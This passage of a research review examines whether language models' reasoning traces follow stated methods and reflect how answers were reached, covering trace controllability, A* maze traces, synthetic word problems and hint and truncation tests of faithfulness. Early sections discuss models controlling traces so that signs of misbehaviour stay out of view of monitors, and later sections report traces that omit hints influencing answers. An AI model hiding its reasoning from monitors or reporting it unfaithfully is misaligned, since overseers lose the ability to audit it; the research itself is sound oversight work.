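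Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar results. Their test suite, CoT-Control, measures how well models follow instructions about what their traces may contain, such as an instruction to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions like this only about one time in twenty. As in ReasonIF, models complied less in their traces than in their answers, and less on harder problems. Larger models complied more, while longer reinforcement learning and longer thinking reduced compliance.

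Yueh-Han and colleagues find this reassuring because developers read traces for signs of misbehaviour. A model that could control its trace could also keep those signs out of it, so the researchers call controllability "undesirable". They say they are cautiously optimistic and recommend that AI companies keep measuring controllability.

The argument for auditing is sound in principle, but ReasonIF's instructions support it only weakly. A trace in a language the user can read is easier to check, but requiring capitals or banning commas doesn't help, and a word limit leaves less to check. The JSON instruction only requires the model to wrap its reasoning in that format, so a single block of prose inside a JSON field might well pass without being any easier for a program to verify.

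A trace that discusses an instruction isn't good evidence of compliance. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) had Qwen3 models answer 541 prompts with thinking on and off, then checked whether their answers followed the instructions. Thinking improved compliance with instructions that require planning across the whole answer, such as those involving counting or structure, but reduced it for instructions that depend on exact details, such as leaving out every comma. A program also scored how closely any passage of the trace related to each instruction. The correlation between that score and compliance was close to zero for both groups of instructions.

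The argument from monitoring also has a weakness, because low compliance is reassuring only if the model lacks control over what its trace reveals. Van Deventer and colleagues point out that a model can fail many of the tests because it always opens its thinking the same way, and such failures are little evidence about its control over the rest of the trace. Kwon's training result suggests that low compliance can also be temporary, since a few hundred examples were enough to raise it.

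It is also unclear whether controllable traces are less informative. For the same 12 models, Van Deventer and colleagues compared how well each model followed instructions about its reasoning with how well another model could judge its behaviour from its traces. On physics questions, models that were better at adding or transforming text had more informative traces, while models that were better at leaving words out had less informative ones. Most of the other tests gave weak or mixed results. These correlations can't settle the question because they cover only 12 models, nearly all of which scored very high or very low on several tests.

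Some newer models are much more controllable. The news site Forkast, covering OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that controllability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026), from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gives Sol a much lower figure of 1.3% at 5,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The two figures for Sol presumably come from different settings, so only figures from the same source can safely be compared. Both sources show an increase, which OpenAI regards as a change in the less safe direction. OpenAI says that preserving its ability to monitor chains of thought is a core goal of its research.

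Forkast also reports that a change in architecture made Astra's traces much less legible than Sol's. Better control over the trace therefore didn't make Astra easier to audit, though the change in architecture makes Astra a poor test of Kwon's argument.

The two goals may conflict less in practice than in principle. A user who wants reasoning in a checkable format can ask for it in the answer, where the models in ReasonIF complied far more often, and leave the trace unconstrained for monitoring. But the model writes the answer after reasoning, so the steps there may describe a tidier method than the one it used.

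## Maze solving: traces checked against the search algorithm

A program needs a record of every operation and a rule for which operations may come next to check strictly whether a trace follows a method. The A* search algorithm supplies both. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to solve mazes by imitating A*, then replayed each model's traces to find the operation that broke the algorithm's rules. This kind of check can also reject a trace that explores legal cells in the wrong order, whereas Apple's simulators accepted any legal list of moves.

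### How A* chooses the next cell

A* looks for a shortest path from a start cell to a goal cell. For each cell it reaches, it stores two numbers. The first, g, is the number of moves in the best route it has found from the start. The second, h, estimates the number of moves remaining as the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Their sum, f = g + h, is the shortest that a path through that cell could be.

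A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. In each round, it takes the open cell with the lowest f, moves it to the closed list and looks at its free neighbours. This is called expanding the cell. New neighbours go on the open list. If A* finds a shorter route to a cell already on that list, it lowers the cell's g. The search ends when A* moves the goal to the closed list.

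Here is a small invented maze.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | | | | |
| y = 1 | | wall | wall | |
| y = 0 | start | | wall | goal |

The first four expansions go as follows.

| Cell closed | Its f | Cells added, with g + h = f | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 3 | (1,0): 1 + 2 = 3; (0,1): 1 + 4 = 5 | (1,0), (0,1) |
| (1,0) | 3 | none | (0,1) |
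| (0,1) | 5 | (0,2): 2 + 5 = 7 | (0,2) |
| (0,2) | 7 | (1,2): 3 + 4 = 7 | (1,2) |

The second expansion, cell (1,0), is a dead end. It is nearer the goal than (0,1), but it has walls above it and to its right, so A* returns to (0,1), which is still on the open list. Only one route continues from (1,2). After four more expansions, A* closes the goal with g = 7. No open cell has a lower f at that point, so no shorter path exists.

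### Replaying the trace

The models write their traces in a format that *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced for Searchformer, a family of maze-solving models. Each operation consists of a verb, the cell's coordinates and its two costs. The first expansion above becomes `close 0 0 c0 c3`, `create 1 0 c1 c2`, `create 0 1 c1 c4`.

The validator keeps its own open and closed lists and updates them as it reads the trace. It rejects an operation that

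- does not fit the format,
- creates a wall cell, or a cell that isn't next to the one just closed,
- closes a cell that is already closed or was never on the open list, or
- closes a cell while another open cell has a lower f.

A trace that stops before closing the goal also fails.

Suppose a model closes (0,1) before (1,0) in the small maze. It avoids the dead end and still finds the shortest path, so it has searched better than A* would have. But it hasn't followed A*, which would have closed (1,0) first because its f was 3 and the f of (0,1) was 5. Only the last rule in the list would detect this departure from the algorithm.

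The paper's later breakdown of errors has no category for violations of that rule, and its categories add up to 100%. Either no trace broke the rule before breaking another, or the later validator didn't test it. If the validator didn't test it, "valid" means only that the model explored reachable cells and updated its lists correctly, which many other search algorithms also do.

A separate program checks the path. It requires every move to lead to an adjacent free cell and the last move to reach the goal, but the path doesn't have to be the shortest.

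### Correct paths with invalid traces

The models have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights and trained only on mazes. The first version of the study used 50,000 training mazes. The journal version, by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), added models trained on 500,000. All the mazes are 30 cells by 30.

Five methods generate the mazes. Wilson's algorithm chooses at random among all possible mazes without loops. Kruskal's algorithm removes walls between unconnected regions, which tends to leave many dead ends. Randomised depth-first search digs forward until it gets stuck and then backs up, which makes long corridors. Mazes from these three methods have only one route between any two cells that doesn't double back. The drunkard's walk digs at random through solid wall and leaves caves with open chambers and loops. The fifth method,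 from Searchformer, turns a random 30% to 50% of the cells into walls and discards mazes that are unsolvable or too easy.

The table gives results for the models trained on 500,000 mazes, with 1,000 mazes in each test set. The last column is for models trained on the wrong traces, an experiment described below.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct paths (%) | Correct paths with an invalid trace (%) | Correct paths after training on swapped traces (%) |
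|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 79.9 | 2.9 | 83.3 |
| Wilson | Kruskal | 83.1 | 4.4 | 85.0 |
| Wilson | Depth-first | 54.0 | 12.6 | 52.6 |
| Wilson | Drunkard's walk | 0.2 | 100 (2 of 2) | 11.7 |
| Wilson | Searchformer | 0.0 | none correct | 0.2 |
| Searchformer | Wilson | 40.8 | 11.0 | 45.8 |
| Searchformer | Kruskal | 44.6 | 7.0 | 51.0 |
| Searchformer | Depth-first | 19.9 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
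| Searchformer | Drunkard's walk | 62.1 | 14.8 | 95.4 |
| Searchformer | Searchformer | 56.2 | 18.9 | 89.1 |

For the model trained on Wilson mazes, valid traces and correct paths were more closely connected than Stechly and colleagues suggest when they call the connection loose. Across its five test sets combined, about 94% of its correct paths came with a valid trace, compared with fewer than a fifth of its wrong ones. Part of this contrast comes from the two kinds of maze with loops, where nearly every path was wrong. On the kind of maze it was trained on, a correct path was a good sign that the model had carried out the algorithm.

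The opposite failure was more common in this model. In 8.2% of its outputs, the search broke no rule but the model then gave a path that didn't match the search, while only about 2.6% had a correct path after an invalid trace. As with the arithmetic procedures, a model can carry out the steps properly and then report a different result.

An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model found the path some other way. One invalid operation fails the whole trace, even if it concerns a part of the maze that the path never enters. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), which uses the proof language Lean to check traces on logic problems, handles this by scoring the whole trace and the final proof separately, so an error in a branch that the model later abandons counts against the trace but not the proof. Even so, models often gave the correct final label without a correct trace.

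A second training run of the Searchformer-style model leaves the exact figures in some doubt. The paper reports valid traces for 42.6% of that run's correct paths on Wilson mazes, down from 89.0% in the first run. But every validity figure for the second run is slightly below the accuracy figure next to it, so the validity figures may be percentages of all mazes rather than of correct paths. If so, the 42.6% should be about 98%.

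Trace length did not reliably reflect difficulty. The rank correlation between the Wilson-trained model's trace lengths and A*'s was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. The researchers also gave a model trained on Wilson mazes 100 trivial cases with the start and goal in open space. It solved five, and in many of the others it kept searching until it had used up its 32,000-token context.

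### Training on another maze's trace

Stechly and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that each maze kept its own correct path but had the A* trace of an unrelated maze. Models trained on this data learned to write such traces, none of which was valid. In 59% of outputs, the first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, generally because the trace started from the wrong cell. In another 31%, it was exploring a wall, and the rest didn't parse.

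These models still found correct paths, and in nine of the table's ten comparisons they found more than the models trained on correct traces. The exception was the Wilson-trained model on depth-first mazes. Some of the gaps are only a few percentage points, but on Searchformer-style mazes, the model trained on that type scored 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones. The swapped models stayed ahead when the researchers repeated the Searchformer-style experiment with different starting weights and, separately, with a different shuffle.

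In the first version of the study, models trained to write a trace before the path solved far more mazes, and it made little difference whether the trace was for the right maze. With 50,000 training mazes, a model trained on paths alone solved 4.0% of Wilson mazes, compared with 50.1% for one trained with correct traces and 51.6% for one trained with swapped traces.

It is not known why irrelevant text helps so much. Stechly and colleagues speculate that the trace works like extra prompt text, making the right path more likely whether or not it means anything to a reader. The extra tokens might also let the network do more computation, or the traces might teach it general facts about grids, such as which coordinates are neighbours. Swapping the traces does not rule out any of these explanations.

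The result also didn't hold in two studies of arithmetic word problems. Puduppully and colleagues found that models trained on swapped traces did no better than models trained without traces. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) found that training on corrupted traces lowered accuracy until further training restored it.

### A larger model with traces in English

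The paper's appendix has the most useful test of how far this extends. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-base, a general language model about 20 times as large, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They prompted it to run A* and record each operation in a fixed sentence, such as "Adding Node with coordinates (x,y) in the open list", followed by the costs, so a validator could still replay the traces. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

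| Fine-tuned on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the model solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. Stechly and colleagues cite the swapped model's improvement over that figure as preliminary evidence that their findings can carry over to pretrained models. The table only partly supports this. Training on paths alone produced the same gain, so the swapped traces added nothing, and they lowered accuracy on drunkard's-walk mazes. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points. For this model, the content of the traces did matter on loop-free mazes where accuracy had room to improve.

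Validity was also much higher with correct traces in training. Every correct path on the three loop-free test sets came with a valid trace, but only 33.7% did on the drunkard's-walk mazes, which have loops. A correct path was therefore still not reliable evidence of a correct search in mazes with loops.

The swapped model is told to run A* on a given maze. It instead writes an A* search of a different maze, in the requested wording, followed by a correct path through the given one. This output would pass checks of its format and answer, even though the trace doesn't follow the instruction. The model was trained to do this, so its behavior doesn't show how often an ordinary model would do the same.

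(The paper's one printed example of a correct trace is garbled. The prompt asks for a path from (21,18) to (10,0), but the trace and the path run between (16,16) and (8,8). Given the perfect validity scores, this is probably a mistake in the illustration and not in the data.)

### Rewarding the path

The researchers next trained the small models further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. The model writes 16 outputs for each maze, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Success depends only on the path, not on whether the trace is valid.

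The table shows how each model performed on the type of maze it was trained on, before and after this stage. The models with partly swapped traces were originally trained on 50,000 mazes, and the others on 500,000.

| Original training | Correct paths (%) | Correct paths with a valid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Wilson, a quarter swapped | 64.7 → 82.5 | 84.9 → 91.9 |
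| Wilson, half swapped | 61.8 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 73.6 |
| Wilson, three quarters swapped | 60.0 → 91.2 | 30.3 → 13.2 |
| Wilson, all swapped | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
| Searchformer, all swapped | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but validity sometimes fell. Among the Wilson models, validity rose when none or a quarter of the original training traces had been swapped, and fell when half or three quarters had been.

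The Searchformer-style model doesn't fit that pattern, since it had learned only from correct traces. Across its five test sets, the share of all mazes with a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 39% to 32%, while the share with a correct path and an invalid trace rose from 6% to 36%. The overall increase in correct paths therefore came entirely from outputs with invalid traces. Formatting errors became less common, which made the traces look more like A*, but they followed the algorithm less closely. The share of outputs whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%.

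### How far the result extends

These models clearly don't need a valid trace to produce a correct path, but they may still use the traces they write. The researchers trained separate models on swapped traces. Quanta Magazine describes this as fully replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, which could be misread to mean that the researchers altered the traces of a finished model. The model trained on correct traces may depend heavily on the traces it writes, but the researchers did not alter those traces to find out.

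Unlike the maze models, large general-purpose models learn from many kinds of text rather than one algorithm's records, so their traces have no single standard of validity. They may also know enough about a task that a trace adds little, as with Qwen3-8B. The reinforcement learning result is probably the most relevant to them, because developers also commonly reward only the answer. Such a reward doesn't depend on whether the trace is valid, though the Wilson model shows that validity doesn't necessarily fall.

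The researchers use the maze results in a wider argument against calling these traces "thinking". But *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) limits the claim, saying that a trace doesn't have to mean anything to a reader, though it sometimes may.

The closest thing to a published reply to the maze study is a remark in Quanta Magazine by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who would put the "scientific" papers of summer 2025 in "big, big air quotes". The study dates from that May, so Bubeck may have had it in mind, but the only specific objection was to Apple's results. More usefully, every researcher interviewed for the article accepted that negative findings, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

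Newer general-purpose models can solve mazes. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on images of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 92 at a low effort setting, using about 1,100 tokens per solved maze. Gemini 3 Flash solved 53 and used 14 times as many tokens. But Gemini's reasoning is hidden, so the researchers could see only how many tokens it used and could not replay its search.

One could test such a model directly by telling it to run A* and write every operation in its answer, in fixed sentences like Qwen's. This would show whether the model can carry out the algorithm when told to, but not how it first found the path.

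## Word problems in which every dependency is known

The solution to a school word problem derives each new quantity from earlier ones, whereas a maze trace logs a search. To check the solution, a checker has to know which quantities each step should use, and ordinary word problems don't come with that information. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced iGSM, a program that generates problems like those in GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school questions, and records every dependency between the quantities. They trained small models on these problems and concluded that the models had learned to reason and plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues trained models the same way and checked how often a right answer came with a valid trace.

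### Counting the organs in a salt marsh

One of their problems gives four facts in random order, then asks how many organs each salt marsh has:

- A manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- A manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is a section of the gut).
- An estuary has 2 walruses.
- A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.

The biology makes no sense because the generator picks the names at random. A correct trace defines one quantity at a time and gives each a letter.

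| Quantity | Letter | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | given | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 336 | 14 |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 39 becomes 16 and 336 becomes 14. Ye and colleagues chose this so that large numbers wouldn't cause additional errors.

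The trace leaves out the walruses, which don't affect the answer. The problem never defines the last two quantities, so solving it requires knowing that ilea and salivary glands are organs, adding them up, and multiplying by the number of manatees. Each line of the table counts as one operation, so this is a five-operation problem.

The checker parses the trace and applies four tests:

1. Each step uses only names that the trace has already defined.
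2. Each step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Writing m = A + w instead of m = Q + w fails the second test, even though A and Q are both 21. That verdict is debatable, because the problem makes Q equal to A, so the substitution is sound algebra and a teacher might accept it. Other substitutions work only by luck. In one printed trace, the model should add 7 to the number of organs an owl has but adds it to the number of cells, and both happen to be zero. The published error counts don't separate these two kinds of substitution.

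The checker can also pass traces that are wrong. Since it doesn't check the operation, a trace with m = Q − w = 3 would pass all four tests and end in 17 instead of 14. The model's actual errors of this kind are subtler. In one problem about the bones in an anteater enclosure, the model had to multiply the number of each animal by the number of bones in one such animal, then add the products. It multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The inputs and the arithmetic were right, so the trace passed, but the answer was 22 instead of 20.

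### Problems longer than any in training

The main model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Puduppully and colleagues trained it from random weights on problems with at most 15 operations, each with a valid trace that had no unnecessary steps. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. The problems with 20 to 23 operations are out of distribution, meaning they differ from the training problems, because they need more steps.

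| Operations | Answers that were right (%) | Traces that were invalid (%) | Right answers with an invalid trace (%) | Invalid traces with a right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 41 (20 of 49) |
| 20 | 83.3 | 19.8 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 29.1 | 12.5 | 33 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 43.3 | 21.4 | 34 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 31.6 | 32 |

At 15 operations, a right answer almost guaranteed a valid trace. At 23, nearly a third of the right answers had an invalid one.

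The last column helps explain why. For problems with 20 or more operations, about a third of the invalid traces ended in the right answer, regardless of length. The model was therefore making more mistakes on longer problems, not getting better at reaching the right answer without a valid trace.

The 31.6% also depends on how well this model solves long problems. Ye and colleagues reported that their model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the 23-operation problems, almost twice the 39.7% for Puduppully's model. At most 23.2% of their model's right answers can therefore have had invalid traces. The true figure was probably much lower, because Puduppully's model scored a similar 77.0% at 20 operations, and 7.5% of its right answers there had invalid traces.

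The figure was fairly stable among the newer models. A second run got only 47.3% of its answers right at 23 operations, but again about 32% of them had invalid traces. Training for twice as long lowered the share with invalid traces to 29%.

### How an answer survives a wrong step

On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 366 of these, the fault is visible from the trace alone, usually because the trace doesn't parse. In the other 384, the fault is visible only when someone compares the trace with the problem, and in 377 of those, a step used the wrong inputs. None of the 750 traces failed because of an arithmetic error.

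In 234 of the 377 traces, the step still gave the right value despite the wrong input. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. Zeros are common in iGSM because a place with nothing listed in it has a total of zero, and any product with a zero in it is zero too. In 4 traces, the model never used the wrong value again.

In the remaining 20, the model used the wrong value in calculating the answer, but the answer was still correct. One problem about a safari park asks for 9 times the difference between two quantities, where the first is defined as 5 more than the second. The model calculated the second as 15 instead of 6. The difference is 5 either way, so the answer is 45, or 22 modulo 23.

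In all 377 traces, the written numbers lead to the answer, so they give no particular reason to think the model found it some other way. A trace with a naming error gives more reason to suspect unwritten work. In it, the model writes f times q, having just calculated q as 13, but then substitutes 0 for q. The quantity that belonged there does equal 0, but the trace never defines it. The model may have worked out that value without writing it down, although 0 would also be the best guess in a problem of this kind.

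### Training on shuffled, swapped and padded traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces that they had altered in three ways:

- **Shuffled:** they replaced the first part of each trace with the same tokens in random order and left the rest alone.
- **Swapped:** they gave each problem the trace of an unrelated problem.
- **Padded:** they included every quantity in the problem, needed or not. These traces are still valid.

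The table shows the percentage of correct answers. About 15% of the problems have the answer 0, so a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. Scores close to that show almost no ability to solve the problems.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, no padding | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
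| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| All padded | 98.9 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| No trace, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped-trace model got 81.7% of the test problems right but never wrote a valid trace. Puduppully and colleagues call such traces "pure ritual". The score is less impressive given that more than half of the problems have five operations or fewer, which a model can often solve without writing anything down. The model trained without traces did better. On 11-operation problems, the swapped-trace model was right only 30% of the time, and beyond the training range it was close to the 15% baseline.

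Two of its printed outputs suggest that the trace had become a fixed preamble. One problem is about a bass and a shark, and the other is about lizards. The model answered both correctly, but before each answer it wrote nearly the same three steps about canned peas and canned broth.

Swapping did much less harm in the mazes of Stechly and colleagues, even on unfamiliar types of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that those mazes vary in layout within a grid of fixed size, while a longer word problem needs more calculations in sequence. That would also explain why the swapped model failed on long problems, since a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write something down.

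Models trained on shuffled traces also never produced a valid trace, because each learned to begin with a block of scrambled text. Yet shuffling the first 10% of sentences, which affected about a fifth of the tokens, did not reduce accuracy, even on problems with 23 operations. A model trained with 30% of sentences shuffled was still far more accurate than one trained without traces.

The scrambled text seems to contain real results that the model uses, even though a reader can't follow it. In one output, the readable steps after the scrambled block use the correct values, 13 and 22, for two quantities that the trace never readably defines. In another, the model takes the value 5 from the block when it needs 19, which leads to a wrong answer. When three quarters or more of the sentences were shuffled, the models mostly failed to stop writing on long problems and scored below the baseline.

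On 23-operation problems, the model trained on padded traces was more accurate than the one trained on unpadded traces, and a second padded run scored a similar 67.0%. The advantage is uncertain because Puduppully and colleagues treat ten-point differences between models as noise. If it is real, it may come from practice with longer traces, since a padded trace for a 15-operation problem can contain more than 15 operations.

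### Leaving out what the question doesn't need

The padded traces were meant to test a claim about planning. Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never calculated a quantity that the question didn't require. They took this as evidence that a model works out which steps it needs before it starts writing. But their training traces never contained unnecessary steps, so the models could have learned from those traces to leave such steps out.

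Training clearly affects whether a model calculates unneeded quantities. The 15-operation problems included an average of 2.66 such quantities, and the model trained only on padded traces calculated 2.45 of them. Only 40% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model, even though 38% of the problems had no unneeded quantities.

When 10% of the training traces were unpadded, the share of unpadded outputs rose to 74%. On problems that had something to leave out, that model wrote an unpadded trace 58% of the time, so it wasn't just reproducing the proportions in its training data. This may be because it always writes the most likely next token, and a needed quantity can come next in either kind of trace, while an unneeded one can do so only in a padded trace.

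Every training problem asks for the one quantity that nothing else depends on, such as the number of organs in a salt marsh. A model could therefore ignore the question and calculate that quantity. To test whether models did this, Puduppully and colleagues also asked for a different quantity, such as the number of a manatee's salivary glands, while keeping the rest of each problem the same. The number of organs in the salt marsh then became irrelevant, as the number of walruses already was.

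On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with padded traces rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The model still tended to work towards the usual end point. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities in the traces were ones that the original question would have required, although these made up only 18% to 28% of those available.

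Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality "fails" when the question changes, but their numbers support only a weaker claim. A model that always calculated everything the original question required would have padded nearly every trace. Over 90% of the correctly answered problems had no padding, so the model must be taking the question into account.

Ye and colleagues ran a similar test earlier and also found some extra steps, which they interpreted as planning errors. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to tell which quantities the model treats as necessary. In more than half the cases where the model calculated an unneeded quantity, the probe had marked it as needed. These extra steps could come from a plan that is sometimes wrong or from a habit of heading for the usual end point.

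The changed question is a useful precaution when checking whether a model follows instructions. A prompt might tell a model to carry out only the necessary steps, but half of the standard 20-operation problems contain no unneeded quantities. A model would appear to comply on those problems even if it could not tell which steps were necessary.

### Auditing harder problems than the ones already checked

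An auditor who tested this model on 15-operation problems would find that 99.5% of its right answers had valid traces, and might reasonably decide to check only the answers. At 23 operations, nearly a third of the answers accepted this way would have invalid traces. The only change was that the problems were longer. The model wasn't hiding anything, and it had never seen an invalid trace in training. Any sample of traces used to justify trusting the rest should therefore include the hardest problems the model will face.

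Checking the syntax and arithmetic helps find the invalid traces behind right answers, but it would miss 95% of them on problems with 15 operations and 51% on problems with 23. The miss rate is lower at 23 because more of the long traces have visible errors. Even so, if the auditor discarded every trace that failed the check, 19% of the remaining right answers at 23 operations would still have invalid traces, compared with about 0.5% at 15.

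Using the wrong input is also a common way to break an instruction. Suppose a prompt tells a model to calculate a commission from the net price, but the model uses the gross price. If the invoice has no tax, the two prices are equal, so the commission and the arithmetic are both right. The auditor has to compare the step with the instruction to find the mistake. On an invoice that includes tax, the same mistake would make the commission wrong.

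The iGSM checker can make that comparison because the generator recorded what each step should use. Most tasks have no such record, so an auditor may have to rely on another model and a reference answer. This can fail badly when the reference answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models error-free physics solutions along with a wrong answer labelled as correct, and the share of these solutions that the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models placed the supposed error in a step before the conclusion. The researchers also found 16 wrong reference answers among the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

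The size of the gap between right answers and valid traces in other models is uncertain. The larger models that Panda and colleagues tested on arithmetic also sometimes reached right answers after a wrong step, but that doesn't show that the gap widens in the same way. Puduppully and colleagues say that their models are too small, and their problems too artificial, for direct conclusions about frontier systems. They also didn't measure faithfulness, so an invalid trace in their results doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

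## Whether the written steps produced the answer

To test whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it records how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to the prompt, cut or corrupt the trace, or restart the model partway through it, then see how the answer changes. Each test measures something narrower than faithfulness.

### Adding a hint

In a hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) as the most comprehensive earlier hint test. In that study, when hints influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1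 39% of the time.

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that option, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that the option came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Five kinds of hint added text to the prompt, and these changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, it was highest for the unauthorised answer key (79.4%) and lowest for the supposed earlier conversation (35.5%).

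DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The measured rate depends heavily on that definition. A second classifier, which accepted keywords such as "professor" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of judges, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave a rate of 97.3%, while Sonnet, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 53.9%. Many traces evidently mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

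The test also can't prove that the hint caused any particular switch. A model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason has about a one-in-three chance of choosing the hinted option, and Young ran each version of a question only once.

A trace that omits the hint may still contain reasoning that the model used. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran hint tests on three small models. When the models switched answers, at least 80% of their traces left out the hint. Replacing those traces with three dots changed 60% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers in one setting, so the model had been relying on traces that the hint test counts as unfaithful.

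Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from gemma-3-4b mentioned it was close to 90%. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But an auditor with a single trace may still be unlikely to see the hint mentioned. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the options, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of finding a mention.

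### Cutting or corrupting the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces from a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model after each sentence and made the model answer from what remained. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without a trace, the model could already answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so written steps could help it more in algebra.

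Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one multiple-choice problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model continued from the altered step and arrived at 6%. This wasn't among the options, so it picked 4.67%. They give this as an example of the model choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The intermediate result of 6% is better evidence that the model used the written steps than the changed answer alone, because 6% follows from the altered step.

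Newer models write much longer traces and often settle on an answer well before the end. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces from three open-weight models after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. They kept only traces that had made the model much more confident. A single sentence usually accounted for most of the rise. Depending on the task, that sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

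Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text mattered by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers up to the decisive sentence and cut the trace there. It kept its answer in 95% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers after that sentence.

Altering half of the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, which is a sizeable effect for text described as "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. The test also can't distinguish a useful check from an empty one. If a model checks its work and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, as it would if the model had written out a check without checking anything.

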